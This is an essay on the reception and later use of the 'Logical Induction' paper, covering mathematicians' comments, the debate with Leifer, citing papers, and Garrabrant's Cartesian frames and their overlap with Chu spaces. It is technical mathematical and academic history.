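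Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether logical inductors have certain properties, including giving a theory credit for facts already known. Corfield's calculation shows that the update is simple once the reasoner treats the theory's agreement with those facts as new information. Finding the initial 10% probability is harder, and a logical inductor's early prices don't help with that.

Mike Shulman, a mathematician who works on category theory and logic, asked whether the algorithm could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, said that in a sense it could. Suppose a program can quickly list hard statements about each of two subjects, and the nth statements in the two lists are usually both true or both false. A logical inductor's prices for the paired statements will then move together, except where pricing them differently predicts the truth better. Shulman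 found this interesting "at least philosophically" but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matched lists.

Benson-Tilsen agreed and gave a more general argument. If mathematicians have a mental procedure for making good guesses, presumably an efficient program could carry it out and bet on the results. The inductor's prices would have to become at least as accurate as those bets, or the program would exploit the inductor.

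This argument is valid for a procedure that makes an endless series of explicit predictions. It is little help with Corfield's cases, because the Poincaré conjecture is a single statement, and the criterion allows the price of any one sentence to be unreasonable until that sentence is settled. The argument also doesn't identify the procedure, which is what Corfield wanted to know. Yuan replied that how people use analogy is probably a matter for cognitive science, whereas the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think. But Corfield had asked about *reasoned* belief, and whether Thurston's evidence supported the Poincaré conjecture is also a question about how one ought to think.

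The mathematician Terence Tao mentioned an alternative to logical induction from a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who treats the beliefs of a limited reasoner as a "pseudo-distribution". Tao added that the idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. An Open Philanthropy reviewer had linked to the same post as a more promising approach to limited computation, but was still sceptical of it.

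John Baez, a mathematical physicist, suggested looking at economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the effort of thinking. Soares replied that he hoped logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He listed questions it might help with, such as which calculations are worth running and how game theory changes for players with limited reasoning, and asked Baez which directions he would like to see.

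None of these mathematicians disputed the theorems or reported checking them. Shulman said during the exchange on analogies that he hadn't read how the algorithm works. The comments show that the question interested people well outside AI safety, and the discussion quickly turned from the paper to related ideas.

### Aaronson's recommendation and Leifer's objection

In his October blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson (2016) wrote that the paper directly addressed a question his readers often raised: how to assign probabilities to statements about distant digits of π. He wrote one paragraph about it, said that he couldn't do it justice there, and hoped that "this sophisticated paper gets the attention it deserves" from mathematicians, logicians, economists and others. Months earlier, Soares had predicted that Aaronson or someone of similar standing would be at least a little excited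 by the two preprints together.

In the comments, the physicist Matt Leifer argued that the paper solves a pseudo-problem. In the usual Dutch book argument, a rational person refuses any bet that is certain to lose, and so must already know every theorem. Leifer would change the rule so that a rational person refuses any bet they *believe* is certain to lose. Mathematicians could then bet either way on the Riemann hypothesis without being irrational, because they don't yet know whether it is a theorem.

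Leifer accepted that his view weakens a standard rule of probability. Ordinarily, if A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. On his view, this holds only if the person assigning the probabilities believes that A and B exclude each other. He thought this was correct. For example, someone may bet on whether the next car will be red or green, and then see a red one with green racing stripes.

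A commenter, Corey, replied that people who work on provable AI safety need probabilities for statements in a formal system, not in ordinary language. He also cited Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few requirements on any numerical measure of plausibility, without mentioning bets. He argued that anyone who accepts those requirements immediately runs into the problem of omniscience, because a contradiction implies everything, and a reasoner who gives a hidden contradiction some probability can be led to any conclusion.

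This doesn't refute Leifer. Cox's theorem assumes that logically equivalent statements get the same plausibility, and Leifer rejects that assumption for equivalences the person hasn't noticed. A contradiction also does no harm until somebody finds it.

A stronger answer is that Leifer's rule permits too much. Someone could always give 50% to the claim that a given late digit of π is a 7, and 50% to the claim that it isn't. The rule allows this, because the two add up to 100% and the person never accepts a bet they believe is certain to lose. But if a tenth of the digits are 7s, anyone can keep selling this person 50-cent shares that pay $1 if a digit is a 7, and gain about 40 cents a share on average. The logical induction criterion rules out this pattern.

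Leifer had already explained that subjective Bayesians, who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, don't think every rational person must learn from experience. They describe beliefs that lead to such learning, for example the belief that the order of a series of observations doesn't matter. He saw logical induction as a result of that kind for mathematics. The disagreement is over whether beliefs can be irrational even when they are consistent by the believer's own standards. People who want to build a reasoner don't need to settle this, since they would want it to learn the frequency of 7s whether or not ignoring it counts as irrational.

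A reader of a later online introduction to logical induction wrote that *defensive forecasting* deserved a mention as a historical precursor. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer developed that method in the 2000s. A forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and a sceptic bets an amount that varies continuously with p. If the sceptic would bet on the event at every p, the forecaster announces 1, and if the sceptic would bet against it at every p, the forecaster announces 0. Otherwise the bet must be zero at some p, and the forecaster announces that p. The sceptic can't profit in any of these cases.

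Logical induction sets its daily prices by the same reasoning, using Brouwer's theorem because it has to price many sentences at once. Its newer elements are the deductive process and the use of plausible worlds to value bets on sentences that may never be proved or disproved.

### Lewis on the academic record

In an online discussion of MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser, Gregory Lewis was more troubled by the quality of MIRI's output than by its choice of problems. He thought AI risk was obscure enough that funding unusual approaches made sense. But MIRI spent about $2 million a year and, in his view, had little to show for it by the usual signs of good research, such as publications, collaborations and praise from academics. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was somewhat harsh, since MIRI had submitted only a selection of its work.

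Soares and a colleague blamed much of the bad review on poor communication and the difficulty of explaining why MIRI worked on these problems. Lewis didn't accept this. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on its ideas, and if even he was still unconvinced, Lewis thought MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

Lewis welcomed the interest in logical induction but said that the bloggers had worked at MIRI or were already in its sphere of influence. He was largely right about Yuan, who, according to Soares, had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013, attended three of its early workshops and sometimes tutored its staff for pay. Soares said that MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms. Lewis's point applies less well to Corfield, Shulman, Tao and Baez, although they were commenting on a post by someone who knew MIRI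 well.

Lewis also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. Lewis conceded after the 2017 grant, and the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request. The bet was about the funder's opinion, which one enthusiastic reviewer had done much to change. Lewis had said that his doubts would last until logical induction "takes off" among academics, and a grant could not show whether it had.

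## Who cited logical induction and what they took from it

By 2026, at least three papers had adapted the betting argument from logical induction to prove something new. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applied it to predicting observations. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applied it to decisions, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) applied it to statements that no finite amount of evidence can settle. All three keep the core of the original proof, which limits what the bettors can lose and then sets prices so that the bettors as a group can't keep winning.

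| | Logical induction | Forecasting | Decisions | Unsettled statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a price | Mathematical sentences | Future observations | The reward from the agent's own choice | Sentences about numbers or the world |
| Who bets | Polynomial-time traders | Any countable list of gamblers | Efficient programs that recommend options | Polynomial-time traders who also play a game |
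| What settles a bet | Proofs | Observations | The reward the agent receives | The result of the game |
| Method of setting prices | Brouwer's theorem and a search | A relative of Kakutani's theorem | An auction | Balancing buyers and sellers of each sentence |

Other authors borrow only the idea of betting against a reasoner, or describe logical induction in passing.

### Forecasting from partial theories

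Many forecasting methods start from a list of complete theories about where the data come from, and their best guarantees hold only if one of those theories is right. Kosoy works with partial theories, such as "every second bit repeats the bit before it", which describe some features of the data and leave the rest open. Formally, such a theory is an *incomplete model*, a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member.

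A forecaster announces a probability distribution over the whole future, and gamblers bet against it at those odds. If the forecast gives a 60% chance that the next bit repeats the last one, a ticket that pays $1 on a repeat costs 60 cents. If the partial theory is true, a gambler who keeps buying these tickets gains 40 cents on each. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of gamblers there is a forecaster against which no gambler with a finite budget can win an unlimited amount. The forecast of a repeat must therefore approach 100%.

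The method also covers theories that only bound a probability. For example, suppose a sensor reports one of three symbols, and 30% of the time it picks the symbol uniformly at random. Each symbol then has at least a 10% chance, whatever the sensor is observing. If the forecast gives one symbol only 4%, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a ticket worth at least 10 cents on average. The gambler may lose on any given day, so the proof has to show that the average gains eventually outweigh the losses.

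It also has to show that a suitable gambler always exists. A forecast that contradicts a partial theory lies outside the theory's convex set, so by the Hahn–Banach theorem a flat surface separates the forecast from the set. That surface gives a bet with a positive expected gain under every distribution the theory allows. With probability 1, the forecasts converge to every true partial theory on the list.

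Kosoy clearly uses logical induction, calling the appendix on gamblers a generalization of the methods behind logical inductors. Kosoy says this version involves no formal logic, allows random observations, and forecasts full probability distributions, so expected values need no special treatment. Kosoy also leaves out computational complexity, and with it the computable algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built, but keeps the existence proof and the way of deriving good behaviour from bets that would otherwise succeed. Kusum, whose predictor uses a reflective oracle to learn the same repeating pattern, lists both Kosoy's paper and "Logical Induction" among the references.

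### From beliefs to decisions

Garrabrant explained in a 2017 forum post why it doesn't work for an agent to choose the option with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor's probabilities. If the agent never takes an option, no bet about the result of taking it is ever tested. The same problem arises in the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. Making the agent occasionally act at random would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues didn't want to require that of a rational agent.

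They illustrate the underlying problem with an agent that can take either 50 cents or a box. The box contains $1 if the agent's own program chooses the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, much like the contrary program that defeats an ordinary oracle. So no deterministic agent of this kind can choose optimally. Their theory makes no use of what an untaken option would have paid.

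In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for ignoring it. It must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and in those tests the total reward must have fallen short of the total promised by an ever-growing amount.

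Neither condition constrains an agent much on its own. An agent could satisfy the first by choosing badly and expecting little. The second rules this out, because a hypothesis that recommended a better option and accurately estimated its reward would pass every test, and its estimates would keep exceeding the agent's forever.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or less if it can't afford that much. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

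For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take 40 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if some very distant binary digit of π is 1. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 90 cents wins some early rounds, loses about 40 cents on average each time, and runs out of money. One that recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents gains about a cent on average per win, so it can keep bidding. A hypothesis that recommends the 40 cents and promises 40 cents breaks even but gets outbid, so the agent learns to take the ticket. If the sure payment were 60 cents, it would learn to take that instead.

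Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, because one that has gone broke must get further chances. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) dollars in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the amount handed out per round shrinks towards zero. By round 1,000, all the hypotheses together have received about $12. No hypothesis can go into debt, so by then the agent's estimates can have exceeded its rewards by at most about 1.2 cents a round on average.

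In the offer with the box, the agent always gets 50 cents when it follows the hypothesis "take the 50 cents and expect 50 cents", and gets nothing when it follows any hypothesis that recommends the box. It therefore learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

Two such agents playing each other can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee alone. For example, they can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. The theorem shows that some pairs of agents do this, but other pairs may not. In general, each player is guaranteed only to end up with at least what it could have secured alone.

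The paper appeared at TARK in 2023 and cites the short version of logical induction, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which appeared there in 2017. It credits Garrabrant and colleagues as partial inspiration and follows them in judging an agent against all programs below some limit on running time. It also proves a similar result about digits of π. But its definition of a rational agent is new, and no proof in the main text relies on a theorem about logical inductors. This is a borderline case under the definition of use given earlier, because the paper adopts the design of the criterion and of the construction but not the results.

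The borrowed design loses the coherence of a logical inductor, whose prices for related sentences become consistent with one another over time. This agent has only a single estimate, for the option it picks. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could restore that coherence. They also conjecture that logical inductors combined with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build their agents, which would be a much more direct use of the original algorithm.

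### Bets that no evidence settles

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, computer scientists at the University of Warwick, call logical induction "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" but propose an alternative. They want markets for statements such as "there is an x such that, for every y, some condition holds". Testing one x can't settle such a statement, because an x that seems to work might fail for a later y, and if it does fail, a different x might still work.

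They object that logical induction ignores how "there is" and "for every" work, and so reveals nothing about how particular cases relate to the general claim. They also say that it depends on a chosen set of axioms without giving a reason to trust them, and that it doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

The first objection is too strong. Peano arithmetic proves that if 7 has some property, then some number has it, so in the limit a logical inductor's price for "some number has it" is at least its price for "7 has it". Garrabrant and colleagues concede the real gap, which is that the price of a general claim need not approach $1 even if every case turns out true. The objection about axioms is better. A logical inductor learns what its axioms imply, and no trader can profit by showing that different axioms would have been a better guide.

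Checking each statement only up to some limit, and raising the limit over time, would not solve the problem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why with the statement "there is a number at least as large as every number". Among the numbers up to 10, the number 10 qualifies, and the same holds for any other limit, but the statement is false when there is no limit.

Their solution adapts a game from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The holder of a share in "there is an x such that..." may swap it for a share in the same claim about a finite set of candidates they choose. The holder of a share in "for every x..." must let an opponent choose the finite set. Once no "there is" or "for every" remains, anyone can check the statement, and the share pays $1 if it is true. For example, if the holder of a share in "there is a number at least as large as every number" names the numbers up to 100, the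 opponent replies with 101, and the share is worthless.

The market opens at a price where traders want equal numbers of shares in a statement and in its negation. It then plays the two groups' strategies against each other, so it wins exactly as often as it loses. Each trader can spend only its own money, and the proof that nobody can exploit this market follows the argument for logical inductors. Setting prices is simpler than in logical induction because a trader's order for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price and never increases as the price rises. The program therefore only has to find the price where demand reaches zero, which doesn't require a fixed-point theorem. The drawback is that traders must estimate the prices of related sentences themselves.

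By the main theorem, if some program can win the game for a statement against every other program, the statement's price tends to $1. Some true statements have no such program, such as "for every program there is a number of steps by which it has halted, if it ever halts". To win, a program would need to name a large enough number of steps for whatever program its opponent picked, which would solve the halting problem. The theorem therefore does not determine this statement's price. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic eventually prices it near $1, because the axioms prove it. The rival market therefore does not improve on logical induction in every respect, but the paper makes serious use of logical induction, since it restates the algorithm and adapts the proof.

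### Borrowed ideas and passing mentions

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes that a language model understands a set of words to the extent that a limited bettor can't make a guaranteed profit from its stated probabilities. Dragonevskiy, whose preprint lists no affiliation, credits logical induction for the intuition. The bettors in this proposal may combine only a few related claims at a time, whereas the traders in logical induction have limited running time.

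One of its theorems concerns a model that has learned from two writers who disagree about a claim. If one writer is 70% likely to be the source when a question is asked in one style and 30% likely when it is asked in another, an exact imitator gives the claim a probability of 70% in the first style and 30% in the second. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim at 30 cents, sell it at 70, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

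Dragonevskiy also trained models against such bettors. This cut the guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until the training also rewarded calibration. The largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, often reached near-zero incoherence by giving near-certain answers to everything. The preprint borrows an idea from logical induction but does not use the theory itself. It takes over no theorem, and its definition covers beliefs at one moment, not learning as proofs arrive.

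Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir also co-wrote *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024), which measures how much a bettor could earn from a model's inconsistent forecasts, such as 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. In its tests, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But correcting a model's answers for some kinds of inconsistency did not reduce other kinds or make its forecasts more accurate. The measure uses an established kind of automated market maker and the Dutch book argument, so it does not depend on logical induction.

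Several works describe logical induction without building on it:

- *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) presents it, along with the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, as a precise version of the economists' hypothesis that markets are efficient.
- *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, suggests that an agent could use it to price the sentence "my opponent cooperates" while still looking for a proof.
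- *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of the computation it needs. Andrew Critch wrote it with David Krueger and is also an author of "Logical Induction", so this is a self-citation as well as a criticism.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center chose a different approach to uncertainty about mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart. A number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 each have this chance independently, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which predicts roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The estimate comes from an argument about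 why primes should behave this way, not from counting past pairs, and it can be overturned if someone notices a connection between the two numbers. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime, until one notices that one of the two is always even.

A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explains why this group did not use logical induction. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, while the group wants estimates that follow from arguments about the quantity being estimated. Christiano already knew the work, having reviewed it for Open Philanthropy.

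### A paper on the same question that does not cite it

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study probabilities over sentences of arithmetic. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demand that a logic of evidence have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people can access. They prove that no computable function can give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and also add up correctly over sentences that exclude each other, which is a version of the limit that Demski and Garrabrant drew from Gödel's theorem.

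The proof shows that such a function would let a program produce a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which logicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible. The program would go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and call each one true or false, always choosing an answer that still has positive probability given its earlier choices. At least one answer always qualifies, and the program would eventually find one.

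The best possible function is therefore only limit computable, as some reflective oracles are. Mercier and colleagues construct such functions and then reject them as useless for finite beings, who can't tell how close a guess is to the limit. They end by saying they don't know how to define a computable probability function that "learns *logically*".

Logical induction is directly relevant to this. A logical inductor's limiting prices satisfy the same two requirements, and each day's prices are computable and improve as proofs come in. Mercier and colleagues might still reject it, since their complaint that the distance from the limit is unknown applies fully here too. Their bibliography includes Ian Hacking, Daniel Garber and Richard Pettigrew on logical omniscience, but not Garrabrant and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that they hadn't come across the work, which had appeared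 ten years earlier.

One paper can't represent a whole discipline. Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring also write about reasoners who miss logical consequences, so their reference lists would be a good place to look next.

### How many of the authors had worked with MIRI

Seven people wrote the four works that took at least an idea from logical induction, which are the three theory papers and Dragonevskiy's preprint. Two of the seven, Kosoy and Abram Demski, gave a MIRI affiliation or email address on the paper. Demski wrote with Oesterheld and Conitzer. The three theory papers have six authors in total, and Kosoy or Demski appears on two of the three.

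None of the seven co-wrote "Logical Induction", so a self-citation search would count all four works as independent. The sample was hand-picked, and printed affiliations don't show ties through workshops, grants or friendships. With only seven authors, one more with a link to MIRI would raise the share from 29% to 43%.

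## Cartesian frames, from forum posts to an arXiv paper

Scott Garrabrant, lead author of "Logical Induction", next studied the boundary between an agent and its world. Logical induction and reflective oracles concern how an agent reasons, while a Cartesian frame records only what an agent could do. Theorists can draw the boundary in different places and compare the results.

### The definition, worked with an umbrella

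A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent and E is a set of options for the environment. The function · takes an option a from A and an option e from E and returns the resulting world a · e, a member of W. The environment's options are the different ways that everything outside the agent might be, and the environment doesn't literally choose among them.

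If both sets are finite, the frame is a table. In his first post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant uses a person who may or may not carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

A property is a set of worlds. "Dry", for instance, is the set of all worlds here except "no umbrella in rain". The agent can *ensure* a property if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can *prevent* it if some row contains none. An agent that can do both *controls* the property.

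Every world in the umbrella row is dry, so the agent can ensure "dry". It can't prevent "dry", because each row contains a dry world. It can't ensure "sun", because both rows contain a rainy world. The only properties it controls are having an umbrella and not having one.

Anyone who models a speaker as an input-output device has to decide whether the output is the movement of the mouth or the words. Cartesian frames don't require this choice, because their definitions don't mention actions. In a frame, the speaker can ensure both, and everything that follows from them.

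### Observation without inputs

Suppose the person sees a reliable forecast before leaving home. That adds two rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if rain | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Umbrella only if sun | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

Frames define observation through an agent's options, not a list of inputs. An agent can *observe* a property if, for any two of its options, it has an option that acts like the first in worlds with the property and like the second in worlds without it. In this table the agent can observe rain, but in the smaller one it can't, because no row there means "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none". The agent with the forecast also controls four properties instead of two, since it can make the umbrella match the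 weather or not match it.

Garrabrant wanted a theory that didn't favour one set of basic actions over another. It is natural to treat carrying and not carrying an umbrella as the basic actions, and "umbrella only if rain" as a complicated policy built from them. One could equally start from matching and mismatching the weather, and describe "always carry an umbrella" as "match if it rains, mismatch if it's sunny".

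He proved that no agent can both control and observe the same property, as long as the environment has at least one option. An agent that could do both would have an option that ensures the property, an option that prevents it, and a third option that copies the preventing option in worlds with the property and the ensuring option in worlds without it. If the third option led to a world with the property, the preventing option would lead to that same world, which is a contradiction. If it led to a world without the property, the ensuring option would lead to that same world, which is also a contradiction.

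The contrary program that defeats an ordinary oracle works the same way. A reflective oracle can avoid this defeat by randomizing, but frames contain no probabilities, so this third option can't exist.

The theorem has some odd consequences. An agent with four rows and one column determines both umbrella and weather, but observes only properties that are certain or impossible. A bystander with a single row observes everything and controls nothing. These results make sense only if "observe" means being able to base a choice on something. The bystander has no choices, so the condition holds trivially.

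Adding a column for a meteor that strikes before the person is born puts the meteor world in every row. The agent then can't prevent any property that the meteor world has, or ensure any property that it lacks. The agent therefore controls nothing, although it can still ensure "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella".

### Morphisms

A *morphism* connects two frames over the same worlds. From (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆), it consists of a function g that maps the first agent's options forward, from A to B, and a function h that maps the second environment's options backward, from F to E. The two must agree about the outcome:

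g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f), for every a in A and f in F.

The agent of the first frame can then play the second frame's game. Translating its option forward leads to the same world as translating the environment's option backward.

There is a morphism from the umbrella frame without a forecast to the one with a forecast. The function g sends "umbrella" and "no umbrella" to the rows with the same names, and h leaves the weather unchanged. There is no morphism in the other direction. Every world includes the weather, so h would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun. Then g would have to send "umbrella only if rain" to a row with an umbrella in the rain and none in the sun, and the frame without a forecast has no such row.

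Garrabrant interprets a morphism as a sign that the second agent is at least as strong as the first. The agent with the forecast is stronger because it has more options, but an agent can also be stronger because fewer things can happen to it. For example, there is a morphism from the frame with the meteor to the same frame without it, in which h maps rain and sun to themselves and nothing to the meteor.

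These two kinds of strength can differ. Suppose a contract takes effect only if both the agent and the environment sign it, and compare this frame with one whose only world is "no contract". The smaller frame can be seen as the larger one after the agent has committed not to sign, which gives a morphism in one direction, or after the environment has promised not to sign, which gives a morphism in the other. Each agent is therefore "at least as strong" as the other, though only the agent in the larger frame can get a contract.

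### Agents inside agents

A driver has three routes. The first gives a result of 1, 5 or 7 depending on conditions, the second always gives 5, and the third, a country road, always gives 6. The driver can ensure a result of at least 6, but only 5 after committing not to take the country road. Garrabrant calls the committed driver an *additive subagent* of the original, meaning an agent with the same environment and fewer options.

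A *multiplicative subagent* is like a member of a team. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the worlds record only whether anybody pressed it. As a team, they control the button completely. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button is pressed, but not that it isn't. Bob's frame is the same with the names swapped. You can't reconstruct the team's frame from these two, because both frames would be unchanged if a third person could also press the button. The reconstruction would work if the worlds specified who pressed it.

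One agent is a subagent of another if the smaller agent and its environment together determine which option the larger agent takes. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that every subagent arises in two steps. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of the resulting team.

Garrabrant also used subagents to recover time, which the definition of a frame leaves out. If the rows of Alice's table are complete strategies for a game of chess with Bob, she can't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. Garrabrant's *externalizing* operation moves the choice of her first move from the agent into the environment. The remaining agent chooses only her later moves and can observe Bob's first move. Repeating this for each move gives a series of agents, each controlling less and observing more than the one before, and the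 order of the series plays the role of time.

### What a frame adds to a decision matrix

A single Cartesian frame is the same kind of table that decision theorists use, with acts as rows, states of the world as columns and outcomes as entries. It doesn't include how likely each column is, how much the agent values each world, or a rule for choosing a row.

Cartesian frames add a way to compare matrices. Ordinary decision theory has no general account of how a team's matrix relates to the matrix of one of its members, or how a matrix changes when the world is described in less detail. Suppose someone can ask for chocolate or not, and the columns of the matrix are the snacks that may be on offer: an orange, an apple, an orange with chocolate, or an apple with chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, and the two fruits are equally good, each orange column becomes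 identical to the matching apple column. That leaves two columns, one where chocolate is available and one where it isn't.

Cartesian frames do not help an agent that knows it will take the $10 bill work out what would happen if it took the $5. The difficulty is finding the right entry for the row the agent won't choose, and a frame's function · already supplies that entry because the theory assumes the agent can freely choose any row. One reader, summarising the sequence in the comments, observed that it models how agency looks from the inside and can't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. The same reader warned against expecting a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

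Another commenter wondered whether W could be the real world in full physical detail. If every pair of options led to a different world, the table would only record the choices. An interesting frame must therefore send some different pairs to the same world, but the commenter argued that the laws of physics don't do this at the smallest scale. On this view, W must be a simplified description, possibly one that a theorist chose to suit a particular agent. The commenter guessed that W was kept fixed to compare an agent with its subagents, and a reply confirmed this.

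### What was already known about Chu spaces

Mathematicians had studied the same object since the 1970s under the name *Chu space*, after Po-Hsiang Chu, a student of Michael Barr. Barr's 1979 book develops the theory of the categories that Chu spaces belong to. A category is a collection of objects together with the maps between them. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) defines a map between Chu spaces as one function forward and one backward that agree on every pair, which is exactly the definition Garrabrant gives for a morphism between Cartesian frames.

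Specialists had mostly used these tables to represent other mathematical objects. An ordered set, for example, becomes a table with its elements as both rows and columns, and each entry records whether the row's element comes before the column's. Pratt's *Chu Spaces* (1999), lecture notes for a school on category theory, also represents topological spaces and vector spaces as tables. The notes use Chu spaces to interpret linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up.

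Much of the machinery in Garrabrant's sequence was therefore standard, and he was open about this. He wrote that his second and third posts would mostly present known facts about Chu spaces, along with his interpretation of them. The facts include these:

- Swapping rows and columns gives another frame, so every result about agents has a counterpart about environments.
- The *sum* of two frames has an agent that picks which of the two games to play. Frames with 2 rows and 3 columns each have a sum with 4 rows and 9 columns, because the environment needs a response to either choice.
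- The *product* has an environment that settles which game it is, and an agent with a plan for each. Frames with 2 rows and 3 columns each have a product with 4 rows and 6 columns.

The umbrella frame with a forecast is the product of a frame where it always rains and one where it is always sunny. Each has 2 rows and 1 column, so the product has 4 rows and 2 columns. The mathematics of that table was old, but Garrabrant seems to have been the first to use it to define seeing a forecast. He also appears to have contributed the definitions of controlling and observing, the theorem that separates them, and the treatment of subagents and time, since all depend on treating the rows as choices.

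Garrabrant gave Chu spaces a new name because his interpretation raised different mathematical questions. The new name probably made the work harder for specialists to notice, since a search for Chu spaces in titles would miss it. According to *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms*, Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman rediscovered Chu spaces in the 1990s as a foundation for a theory of information flow, and Valeria de Paiva and Peter Vojtáš each worked with a closely related category. Its account of related work does not include Cartesian frames. No specialist in Chu spaces seems to have published a response to Garrabrant's interpretation.

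### From the forum to arXiv

Garrabrant began posting about Cartesian frames on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in the second half of October 2020, after developing the ideas for about a year. He planned to post on most weekdays until 11 November. He also gave online talks and held office hours on Sundays, and another forum member ran a reading group. In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk on 25 October, Garrabrant (2020) named three conceptual sources: Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment, Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and game theory.

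The finished sequence, also called *Cartesian Frames*, has twelve posts of mathematics and a thirteenth that announces the arXiv version. Readers did some refereeing in the comments. One found a small mistake in the proof that an agent who can observe two properties can also observe whether at least one of them holds, and Garrabrant corrected it. Another was translating the theory into HOL, the logic that Fallenstein and Kumar had used for their work on self-trusting programs, and asked whether the theory needed infinite frames.

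The question arose because the software needed all the frames over W to form a set, which is impossible if every frame is included. Any set of frames could serve as the rows of a new frame, so there would be at least as many frames as sets of frames, which contradicts Cantor's theorem. Garrabrant answered that he had mostly been imagining finite cases and that little would be lost.

The praise was warm, though some came from people who had struggled with the mathematics. One reader, reviewing the best posts of 2020, gave the introduction a very high score for capturing something philosophically important, but admitted missing the idea entirely on the first few readings.

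The arXiv paper followed in September 2021. Garrabrant wrote it with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, both of the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine, and MIRI supported the research. It is a paper for philosophers:

| | Forum sequence | arXiv paper |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | People interested in agent foundations | Decision theorists and formal epistemologists |
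| Starting point | The flaws of models like AIXI | Sets of acts that an agent can choose from |
| Category theory | From the second post onwards | Mostly in an appendix, after the tables |
| Links with linear logic | Several posts | Left for future work |
| Last topic | Time | Ways of making one agent from another |
| Outside checking | Public comments | A university research group and named colleagues |

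The three authors explained that they put the tables first because decision theorists know them better. They changed their references to suit those readers. The paper cites Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey on decisions, and Christian List and Philip Pettit on group agency, but not Hutter, Pearl or *Embedded Agency*. It cites Barr's book but not Pratt, although the forum sequence had sent readers to Pratt's guide to the literature. The paper contains little about the theory's origins in AI safety or about earlier work on Chu spaces.

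Lopez-Wild is almost certainly the same person who, with Mercier and Spiegel, wrote the 2026 paper on probabilities over arithmetic. That paper does not cite logical induction, although he had already published with logical induction's lead author and so had probably heard of the work. The three may have thought it irrelevant to their question, or just left it out.

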